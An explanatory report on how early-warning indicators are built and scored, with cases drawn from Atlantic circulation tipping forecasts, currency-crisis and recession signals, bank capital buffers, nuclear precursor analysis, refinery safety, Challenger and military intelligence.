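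Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's figures have changed since their April 2023 preprint, which gave 2057, with a range of 2034 to 2128. ScienceBlog's report on a later study cites the range as 2025 to 2095. In a data archive, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), the Ditlevsens disclosed two coding errors in their original files, and the journal published an *Author Correction* in August 2025. Subtracting global warming from the data once instead of twice has a much larger effect than these changes, moving the estimate from 2065 to 2123. The Ditlevsens prefer subtracting it twice because that best fits an independent estimate of the circulation between 1957 and 2004, but that is a short period on which to base a difference of 58 years.

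Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, repeated the exercise with other temperature records and other proxies for the circulation. Even when they assumed that a tipping point was approaching, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*. They slowly added fresh water to a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, first with a strong feedback between salt and current, then with a weak one. The circulation collapsed abruptly under the strong feedback and declined smoothly and reversibly under the weak one, but autocorrelation, variance and a third indicator rose significantly in both runs. Slowing down can therefore show that a system is becoming less resilient without showing that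 a tipping point lies ahead.

Gaps in old measurements can also create a false trend. Rietkerk and colleagues describe an ocean salinity record whose gaps were filled with the average for 1971–2000. Early decades have more gaps, so their variance is artificially low, and it appears to grow as measurements replace the average. They add that the uncertainty is no reason to delay cutting emissions, given how bad a collapse could be.

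Even a genuine warning signal may not show what kind of change is coming. Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*, said the instability in the Atlantic overturning circulation might mean a change in where deep water forms rather than a full shutdown. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a model in which two northern regions can shut down separately. Different measurements in the model showed different trends, which made it hard to tell a partial collapse from a full one or predict when either would happen.

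Other researchers think the evidence of danger is stronger than these objections suggest. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that observations and models now agree. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) uses an indicator that does not rely on critical slowing down. The researchers simulated a collapse of the circulation in a detailed climate model and looked for a physical quantity that changed beforehand. They chose the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and reconstructions of the present ocean indicate that the circulation is heading towards tipping. When they tried the usual statistical indicators on the same simulated collapse, the result depended on which years they analysed. Their indicator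 has a clearer physical basis, but the evidence linking it to a collapse still comes from a model.

Neither side can settle the matter with the available measurements. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, report that modern instruments have recorded no tipping, and that detecting a trend in the circulation probably requires 30 to 70 years of continuous data. The main monitoring array has a little over 20 years of data. The Florida Current, which is part of the system, has stayed broadly stable for four decades, but deep mixing in the Labrador Sea, which helps feed the circulation, weakened and at times stopped between 2021 and 2023.

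The models are also in dispute. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that the last full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the latest generation of models, though it had less confidence in this than earlier assessments did. When modellers extended the runs to 2300, the deep circulation shut down in every model under the highest emissions. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether the models are now too unstable, after years in which most specialists thought them too stable. They also report that these models show no critical slowing down in their historical simulations, so the absence of the signal would offer little reassurance.

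Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, suggest that the method might need centuries of data. In their climate model, the indicators gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record that the Ditlevsens used covers 150 years. The risk of collapse is serious enough to plan for, but the predicted dates are too uncertain to use as a trigger.

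### Testing on systems that did not collapse

Ecologists can sometimes test warning signals by experiment. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a small Michigan lake dominated by plankton-eating fish, and compared it with a similar lake nearby that they left alone. The food web in the first lake reorganised over about three years, and warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

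Few ecosystems allow a test like that. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models, partly because long, high-quality records are rare. It cites a large analysis of field data that could seldom detect the threshold responses the theory predicts. New monitoring is producing much more data, but data quality remains a problem.

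Because of this scarcity, researchers may be tempted to test a signal on famous collapses, where the data are good and the outcome is known. This makes signals look better than they are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lakes will collapse, and that a signal appears in 16 of those 20 and in 196 of the other 980. A researcher who studies only collapsed lakes finds that the signal came first in 80 per cent of cases. But the signal appears in 212 lakes in total, and only 16 of them will collapse, so a manager who sees it in a lake that has not yet collapsed should put the chance of collapse at under 8 per cent. *From trends to optimized forecasts* compares this mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court considers how well the evidence fits a guilty person but not how many innocent people it would also fit.

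The remedy is to include systems that did not tip and to start from an estimate of how common tipping is. For lakes, researchers could make that estimate by counting how many have tipped. For the Atlantic, it has to come from models and evidence from the distant past. Lohmann argues that predictions of human-caused climate tipping need an especially strong theoretical basis because there is no earlier case to check them against.

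### Scoring signals of currency crises

Economists have many more cases to test, including periods without a crisis. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart studied 20 countries from 1970 to 1995 and counted 76 crises, which they defined by unusually large falls in the currency or in the central bank's reserves. They scored each indicator every month, counting a signal as good if a crisis followed within 24 months and false if none did.

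| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A | B |
| **No signal** | C | D |

They then compare how often the indicator signals in quiet times with how often it signals before a crisis:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

Suppose that 40 months in a country's record fall within the two years before a crisis and 200 do not. An indicator signals in 16 of the 40 months (40 per cent) and 20 of the 200 (10 per cent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives a ratio of 0.25. An indicator that signals at random scores about 1, and a higher score is worse than random. For each indicator, Kaminsky and her colleagues chose the trigger that gave the lowest ratio. They set it as a percentile of each country's own history so that the indicator would not signal constantly in countries with volatile figures.

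The best indicator was a currency that had become expensive relative to its trend after adjusting for inflation, with a ratio of 0.19. The ratios for imports and bank deposits were above 1. The indicators typically gave their first signal a year to a year and a half before the crisis, early enough for a government to change policy.

The trigger with the lowest ratio is not always the most useful. In the example, a stricter trigger that fired in only 2 of the 40 months before crises and 1 of the 200 quiet months would have a ratio of 0.1, which looks much better than 0.25, but it would miss 95 per cent of the months before crises. The ratio also leaves out costs. A finance minister for whom a crisis costs fifty times as much as a precaution should accept more false alarms than the trigger with the lowest ratio would give.

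*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo, 1999) tested how well three existing models, if used in late 1996, would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, the signals method, was somewhat informative but still unreliable, and it performed worse on new cases than on the data used to set its triggers.

### Composite indexes and the yield curve

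Business-cycle forecasters usually combine their indicators into one number, as Moore did. The Conference Board, an American research group, now publishes the successor to the early US indexes. The index has ten components, including factory hours, building permits, share prices and consumers' expectations. The Conference Board calculates each component's monthly change and gives steadier components more weight so that the most volatile don't dominate. It then adds the weighted changes and applies the total to the previous month's index.

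Suppose an index has two components. Building permits typically move by 5 per cent a month and factory hours by 0.5 per cent. Weights in inverse proportion to those movements, scaled to add up to one, are about 0.09 and 0.91. If permits fall by 5 per cent and hours rise by 0.25 per cent, the index changes by

(0.091 × −5) + (0.909 × 0.25) = −0.23 per cent

In the Conference Board's leading index, a typical fall in permits outweighs a rise in hours half the typical size. Combining series limits the error when one of them gives a wrong signal, provided they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Before treating a decline as a sign of recession, the Conference Board also checks how far the index has fallen over six months and how many components are falling with it.

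One of the best single indicators of a coming recession is the slope of the yield curve, the difference between interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Lenders normally want a higher rate for ten years than for three months. When investors expect a downturn, they expect the central bank to cut rates, which pulls long-term yields down. If long-term yields fall below short-term yields, the curve has inverted. The high short-term rates that usually accompany an inversion also discourage borrowing, so the indicator partly measures a cause of recessions.

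Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin (1996), in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, used the gap between ten-year and three-month yields to estimate the probability of recession four quarters ahead. The probability is 5 per cent when the ten-year yield is 1.21 percentage points above the three-month yield, 50 per cent when it is 0.82 points below, and 90 per cent when it is 2.40 points below. A planner can compare these probabilities directly with the ratio of cost to loss.

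The yield curve inverted before all eight US recessions that began between 1969 and 2020. That record calls for caution because it counts the 2019 inversion as a correct warning of the 2020 recession, even though bond investors in 2019 did not foresee a pandemic.

### The US recession that did not come

In 2022 the main indicators began to point to a recession. The Conference Board's index fell for about two years, and the organisation kept predicting a recession until February 2024. The three-month yield rose above the ten-year yield in late 2022 and stayed there, with few breaks, until December 2024. In 2023 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's yield-curve model put the chance of a recession in May 2024 at about 70 per cent.

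The Sahm rule gave a third alarm in July 2024. It signals that a recession has started when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The rise that July was 0.53 points. Claudia Sahm, the economist the rule is named after, doubted the signal because many new immigrants had been looking for work, which can raise unemployment without layoffs.

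The US economy grew by nearly 3 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. It shrank slightly in the first quarter of 2025, when companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs, and then grew again. At the end of 2025, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, had identified no peak in economic activity after February 2020. The bureau can take a year to announce a peak, as it did for the one in December 2007, but at the end of 2025 there was no sign that it had missed a recession in 2023 or 2024.

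With a one-year limit, the long inversion was a false alarm. That doesn't prove the 70 per cent estimate wrong, since three such forecasts in ten should end without a recession. The old relationship may also have weakened. The Federal Reserve had bought large quantities of long-term bonds, which lowers their yields and makes an inversion more likely. Many households had fixed their mortgages at low rates before 2022, so higher rates hurt them less. But economists can usually find a reason after a miss, and one episode can't show whether the indicator has stopped working or the miss was due to chance. In mid-2025 the Conference Board's index again met its criteria for a recession signal, but this time the organisation did not forecast a recession.

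### The credit gap and bank capital

Bank regulators have tied an indicator to a prepared response. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe found in *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability* (2002) that unusually rapid credit growth tends to come before banking crises. Regulators measure this growth with the credit-to-GDP gap, the total debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of national output, minus its long-term trend. They estimate the trend with a statistical filter that uses only data available at the time.

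The gap guides the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of shareholders' money that banks build up in a boom and may use in a crisis. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published the formula in 2010. The buffer is zero while the gap is at or below 2 percentage points. It then rises in a straight line to 2.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, when the gap reaches 10 points. Between those limits,

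buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose credit is 156 per cent of GDP and its trend is 150 per cent. The gap is 6 percentage points, so the buffer is 2.5 × 4/8, or 1.25 per cent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 400 billion euros needs 5 billion euros of extra capital.

The scheme covers every step from indicator to action, which is why it has attracted people designing rules for AI. Banks normally get up to 12 months to meet an increase, since raising capital takes time, while a cut takes effect at once. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, so that banks could keep lending. The gap is only a guide, and national regulators may depart from it.

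Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend against which the ratio is measured, because the trend's latest value is hard to estimate until more years of data arrive. Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The Credit-to-GDP Gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, reply that a regulator needs a number that predicts crises when it first appears, whether or not it later proves a good estimate of the trend. This is the right test, and the gap has passed it in samples of many countries, but each regulator has to decide about a single country that may have had only one crisis in its modern history.

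Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, object to using the ratio of credit to output. When output falls in a recession, the ratio can rise even though nobody is borrowing more. A regulator who followed the formula mechanically might then tell banks to raise capital when the economy most needs loans. After a long boom, the formula has the opposite problem. The boom raises the ratio's trend, so the ratio can stay below it for years while lending recovers. Britain's regulators have therefore made 2 per cent the normal buffer and kept it there when the formula would have given zero.

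### Past events, revised data and policy

Economists have a better record of past events than climate scientists, but it is still limited. The US has had only a dozen recessions since 1948. Researchers get a larger sample of currency crises by combining countries, which assumes that a signal means much the same in Mexico as in Thailand. The crises also come in clusters, so the 76 cases provide fewer than 76 independent tests. Climate scientists have no instrumental record of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. They can run a model thousands of times, but the runs all share that model's errors.

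Both fields also test their signals on better data than a decision maker would have had. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, used the US index as first published, before statisticians revised the figures and changed the components. Much of its apparent forecasting ability disappeared. The yield curve avoids this problem because past interest rates are not revised. The Atlantic temperature record has a similar but less visible weakness, since today's version contains decades of corrections and filled gaps, and another team's corrections can produce a different date.

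Policy reactions also make warnings harder to score. A central bank that sees an inverted curve may cut interest rates and prevent the recession, so that a useful warning is counted as a false alarm. In the fishery model, managers changed what they did because there was no warning. Greenhouse gas emissions respond to warnings much more slowly than interest rates do, but cutting them rapidly would also make an extrapolated tipping date wrong, because the method assumes that the pressure keeps growing. With a fast enough cut, the circulation might even cross its threshold briefly and recover. To score such a warning fairly, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.

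## Operating records in engineering: inspection, near misses and safety indicators

A large refinery has thousands of pumps, valves and pressure vessels, and some of them develop faults every week. Its engineers can therefore measure how much warning a fault gives. Disasters are much rarer, so the engineers also study near misses and small accidents, hoping that these have the same causes.

### The P-F interval

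A worn bearing usually vibrates, then grows noisy and hot, and finally seizes. Maintenance engineers define the potential failure (P) as the point at which someone could first detect the fault, and the functional failure (F) as the point at which the machine stops doing its job. The P-F interval is the time between them.

An inspector who comes once a month may find a fault up to a month after it became detectable, and that delay uses up some of the warning:

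shortest warning = P-F interval − inspection interval

Suppose that vibration readings can reveal a worn pump bearing 8 weeks before it seizes, and that the plant needs 3 weeks to order and fit a new one. Readings every 8 weeks could leave no time to replace the bearing. Readings every 4 weeks leave at least 4 weeks, which is enough. The longest interval that works is 5 weeks, because it still leaves the 3 weeks the plant needs.

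The usual rule, according to Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination*, is to inspect at half the P-F interval. That works only if the repair takes less than the other half. If a new bearing took 6 weeks to arrive, the plant would need readings every 2 weeks, or a spare bearing on the shelf. (AI developers face a similar calculation when they decide how often to test a model.)

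Inspectors also miss faults. If each reading detects a worn bearing nine times out of ten, and one miss doesn't make the next more likely, readings every 4 weeks give the plant its 3 weeks' notice for 92 per cent of faults. Readings every 2 weeks raise that to over 99 per cent, because every fault can then be detected in time at two or three readings.

The P-F interval also varies from one bearing to the next, so engineers quote an average, as Maintenance World explains. If the quickest bearings seize 5 weeks after the first sign, readings every 4 weeks could leave only a week to replace them. It makes sense to plan for the quickest bearings where a failure could kill someone. How often bearings fail doesn't affect how much warning they give. A pump that fails every year and one that fails every ten years need the same inspection interval if their P-F intervals are the same, although the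 plant may decide that the second pump isn't worth inspecting.

Airlines did much to develop this approach. In a 1978 United Airlines report for the US Defense Department, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap set it out and found that only 11 per cent of aircraft components clearly became more likely to fail as they aged. Replacing the others at a fixed age did little to improve reliability, so it was better to look for signs of trouble. According to WBDG, a US guide to building design, replacement at fixed intervals still suits parts that corrode, wear down or weaken with use.

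### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so most faults do no harm to the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to estimate how close such faults come to damaging the core. An expert review had recommended something similar in 1978, and in March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

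Nuclear plant operators must by law report failures of safety equipment. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers screen out about 85 per cent of these reports. Analysts then enter the more serious events into a computer model of the combinations of failures that could damage that plant's core. They treat everything that failed as certain to fail, and give everything that worked its usual chance of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that core damage would have followed from what went wrong.

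Suppose that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency diesel generators is out of service for maintenance. The other starts, and nothing worse happens. In the model, the power cut and the missing generator each have a probability of 1. If the second generator fails to start 5 per cent of the time, and the crew would then fail to restore power in time in 10 per cent of cases,

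conditional core damage probability = 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

With both generators available, and failing independently, the same storm would have scored 0.00025.

Many faults come to light without any emergency. A test might show that a generator could not have started at any time in the past three months. Analysts then calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage over those months. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance of a power cut in that time, and the chance of core damage after a power cut was 0.005 with the generator failed, compared with 0.00025 normally. The increase is then 0.01 × (0.005 − 0.00025), or about 5 in 100,000.

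An event is a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, an important precursor if it scores at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The storm is a significant precursor and the dead generator an ordinary one. If a reactor shut down suddenly, the event must also score higher than a standard serious fault at that plant, such as a permanent loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives the example of a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The fire scored 6 in a million, below the plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor.

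### What fifty years of precursors show

The programme's first report was *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982). According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the first report identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports for 1969–79 and estimated one severe core damage accident for about every 430 years of reactor operation. Critics challenged its choice of events and its statistics. The next report, on 1980–81, found precursors about as often but rated them less serious, and its estimate of the accident rate was one-fourteenth of the first report's.

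Sattison warns against inferring an overall trend in risk from these reports, because the programme kept changing its models and screening rules. The NRC does see a large improvement since 1969. It accepts that early analysts may have overestimated the danger of some events, but they also screened out faults that would count today, so the true number of early precursors was probably higher. Hunter counts 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the fewest in any ten-year period, while an earlier NRC report counted 138 in the decade it covered. There is no clear trend within the latest decade, but 2 of the 74 precursors account for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so the count can stay flat while the risk changes a great deal.

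The NRC lists 57 significant precursors, of which 41 occurred before 1980 and only one since 2000. The list leaves out Three Mile Island, where core damage occurred. The scores of the 41 early events add up to about 1.0, so about one core damage accident would be expected, which matches the one at Three Mile Island. This match is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the scores. Two events supply 0.7 of the total: a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. A single accident is also compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

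One entry on the list shows what the programme might have prevented. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew shut off the leak. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in early 1978 that operators elsewhere might cut off the emergency cooling water during such a leak. The company had not passed the warning to its customers when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another of its reactors, and the operators made that mistake. Nobody calculated the 1977 event's score, one in 1,000, until after the accident.

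### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Liquid escaped through the tower's relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air, then erupted from the stack in what the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board calls a "geyser-like release" (CSB, 2025). The release formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007).

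In 2004 the refinery's rate of recordable injuries, the safety measure its managers used most, was the lowest in its history, although three workers died there that year. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP judged its safety by injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). She also said that senior managers and directors either did not receive or did not respond to information about process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions (Claims Journal (2007)).

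Injury rates mostly reflect hazards, such as falls, that have little to do with explosions. Earlier incidents were a better warning. In the decade before the explosion, the same stack had released flammable vapour in eight serious incidents, and the tower had overfilled during most start-ups. Federal safety inspectors also concentrated on sites with high injury rates. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, they had made only one planned process-safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998, despite its history of fatal accidents.

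### The four tiers of Recommended Practice 754

The board asked the industry to agree on better indicators. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineers' organisation, published a set in December 2007. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, built on them in *Recommended Practice 754*, a standard released in April 2010. The standard, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers.

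| Tier | What it counts | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Releases with greater consequences | A leak that causes a death or a major fire | Public reporting |
| **2** | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that causes a minor injury | Public reporting |
| **3** | Challenges to safety systems | A tower filled above its safe limit | Within the site |
| **4** | Operating discipline and management | Overdue repairs to safety equipment | Within the site |

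At Texas City, the faulty gauge would have appeared in Tier 4 and the earlier overfilling in Tier 3. The explosion was a Tier 1 event.

Tier 1 events are the most closely connected to disasters, but they are too rare to guide a single site. A refinery that averages one every two years has a 61 per cent chance of having none in a given year. If conditions worsen and the average doubles to one a year, that chance is still 37 per cent, so managers learn very little from a single year without one. Tier 3 and Tier 4 events are much more numerous, but managers have more difficulty knowing which of them could have led to an explosion. The nuclear programme handles this by estimating how dangerous each event was, whereas a refinery that counts every alarm equally can't distinguish trivial events from near disasters.

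### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Many safety managers still rely on an idea from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, who wrote in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If the ratio were fixed, cutting the small accidents would cut the large ones too. Later studies give conflicting evidence on whether this happens.

The best evidence that minor injuries can warn of later deaths comes from mining. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore followed more than 25,000 mine sites over 13 years. Sites with more reported minor injuries were more likely to have a death later, though the strength of the link depended on how the researchers graded severity. Minor injuries and deaths are also comparable here because many of the hazards that injure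 miners can kill them.

Some other datasets do not show this link. Matthew Hallowell and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed recordable injury rates covering more than 3 trillion hours of work over 17 years. They attributed 96 to 98 per cent of the changes in the rate to chance and found no discernible association between the rate and deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared major US airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents and accidents had slightly lower passenger death risk, with correlations between about −0.1 and −0.3. Correlations that small, from so few airlines, could easily be due to chance.

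Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found a correlation of −0.82 between accident rates and death rates in Finnish construction for 1977–1991, so deaths were more common when fewer accidents were reported. This more likely reflects underreporting than a protective effect of minor accidents, since employers can leave a sprained wrist out of the records much more easily than a death.

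None of these studies tests whether process-safety indicators predict explosions. *Process Safety Indicators, a Review of Literature* (Paul Swuste and colleagues, 2016) concluded that nobody had yet found a dependable indicator. The four tiers are a sensible way to look for trouble, but no one has established their hit rate.

### When a low count earns a reward

Companies often give bonuses to managers with low injury rates, and clients prefer contractors with low rates. These rewards encourage people to prevent injuries, but also to leave them unreported. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti (2008) measured underreporting by 38 contractors on a large American construction site by comparing their official injury logs with medical claims. Contractors whose employees thought the company took safety seriously failed to log 47 per cent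 of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 81 per cent where employees thought it did not.

If two such contractors each had 100 injuries, the first would log 53 and the second 19. A client comparing the logs would conclude that the second was almost three times as safe. Tracking one contractor over time has the same problem, because a falling count can mean fewer accidents or fewer reports.

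Nuclear regulators reduce underreporting by compelling plants to report. Resident inspectors work at every US plant and penalties for hiding an event are severe, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Aviation instead protects people who report. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they do so within ten days. Such a system is useful for finding hazards but unsuitable for ranking airlines, because more reports may be a good sign. There is a similar case for keeping Tier 3 and Tier 4 figures inside a refinery, because a plant manager may discourage people from recording alarms once headquarters bases bonuses on those figures.

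### Challenger and the damage that became normal

NASA had full records of the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The rings were not supposed to sustain any damage, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found one scorched by hot gas. The shuttle returned safely from that flight and from later ones with similar damage.

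Each time a flight damaged the O-rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found that it fell within or near the range that earlier flights had survived, and accepted it as a known risk. Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls this the normalisation of deviance. After one ring eroded by a third of the depth at which it would fail, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. In July 1985 NASA made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launching, then waived that constraint for one flight after another.

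The space shuttle's record of safe returns was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights, and 7 of those flights had damage in the type of joint that later failed. Seven damaged flights without a disaster show that the damage was usually survivable, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level they are still compatible with a 35 per cent chance of disaster on each flight with such damage.

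The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because the forecast was so cold. They argued mainly from flights with damage, and among those seven the pattern is unclear, since damage had occurred at joint temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The 16 undamaged flights make the danger much clearer:

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
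|---|---|---|
| **Below 65°F** | 4 | 0 |
| **Above 65°F** | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be 1 in 253. The missing evidence was in the flights without damage, just as it was in the lakes that did not collapse. NASA managers questioned the engineers' reasoning, Morton Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and Challenger launched at about 31°F.

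In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the same 23 flights to estimate that the chance of a disastrous joint failure at 31 degrees was at least 13 per cent. Michael Lavine (1991) objected that no flight had been colder than 53 degrees, and that other reasonable curves through the data give very different answers at 31. He was right about the figure, but NASA didn't need an accurate one to decide to wait for a warmer day. Waiting would have done so little harm, compared with losing a shuttle and its crew, that even a far smaller risk would have justified it.

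### Where the methods work

A plant that has replaced hundreds of identical bearings can measure their P-F interval and how much it varies. The nuclear programme pools reports from about a hundred reactors. The shuttle had made only 24 flights before the Challenger accident, under conditions that changed from one flight to the next, so NASA had no reliable failure rate against which to judge a scorched O-ring.

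Engineers need fewer cases when they understand how a part fails. They know how fast a crack grows in a given metal under a given load, so they can estimate the P-F interval of a new part before any has broken. Precursor scores rely on this kind of knowledge even more, because they can't account for a route to an accident that the model's builders left out. Hunter reports that the latest decade of events revealed no new kinds of component failure, which suggests that the models cover most of what goes wrong inside a plant. But most of the models don't include fires inside the plant, so analysts have to estimate that risk separately, even though the Browns Ferry fire has the highest score on the NRC's list.

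To be useful as indicators, small faults also have to be frequent, and someone has to report them. When a diesel generator fails a monthly test, its owner learns of the fault with little harm done. The generator may otherwise run only in an emergency, so without such tests the owner might first learn of the fault when the power goes out.

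## Case histories of warnings that were missed or not acted on

An intelligence service has to judge whether a neighbour will invade by watching what its army does, while the army hides as much as it can. American analysts began developing a method for this in the late 1940s. Grabo (2002), who worked as a US warning analyst for some thirty years, describes it in *Anticipating Surprise*.

### Building an indicator list

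The method starts with the steps an attacker can't avoid. Any country that plans to invade must supply its troops for combat, move them or put them on alert, and order them to attack. Most also prepare their own public. Analysts list these steps and use military history, the country's doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises to work out what an observer might see at each one. "Mobilisation" is too vague to watch for, so a full list may break it into a dozen or more specific actions.

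| What the attacker has to do | What an observer might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Call up soldiers** | Reservists missing from their jobs | Annual training |
| **Move units to the border** | Trains carrying tanks | An exercise |
| **Supply them for combat** | Live ammunition, field hospitals, stocks of blood | Hard to find |
| **Prepare the public** | Hostile broadcasts | Bargaining, or domestic politics |
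| **Give the order** | Usually nothing | None needed |

Most of these signs also appear in peacetime, so analysts have to know what is normal. Grabo's main tool for spotting departures from normal is a chronology that lists each unusual event under the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. Analysts may then find that reports received weeks apart describe preparations that began on the same day.

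Grabo estimates that things are normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an agency with no current information can report a normal situation every day and usually be right. Its readers may wrongly conclude from this record that the agency would notice a change.

The indicator list is a poor guide to timing. Agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but gave this up because attackers did not keep to the order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months. The Soviet army took only a few days to prepare before it crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956. Signs may even become rarer in the two weeks before an attack, because the attacker has finished preparing.

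Grabo also complains of colleagues who find a harmless explanation for each sign in turn. Judging the signs one at a time can hide how likely an attack is. Suppose the chance of an attack is 5 per cent and analysts see five signs, each twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Any one of them raises the chance only to about 10 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. If the signs are independent, all five together raise it to 63 per cent. But if a single exercise would produce all five, together they are little more evidence than one, and the doubters have a point. The most useful signs are therefore those that an exercise would not produce.

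Even before a major war, an attacker takes only some of the steps on a full list, and intelligence services see only some of those. Grabo says that ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself. Someone has to judge what the items mean together and persuade a person with authority to act. (Researchers have recently proposed a similar list for loss of control of AI.)

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

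On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) reviews the evidence American officials had before the attack. Codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, translated in October, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of the harbour. In the second half of November, naval intelligence lost track of Japan's main aircraft carriers.

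Wohlstetter calls evidence that pointed to the attack on Pearl Harbor a signal, and irrelevant or misleading evidence noise. Tokyo's request for reports on ships at Honolulu did not stand out, because Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Japan's carriers had dropped out of radio contact before, when they were in home waters. Much of the noise was accurate. Many signs pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, and Japan did attack there within hours of Pearl Harbor.

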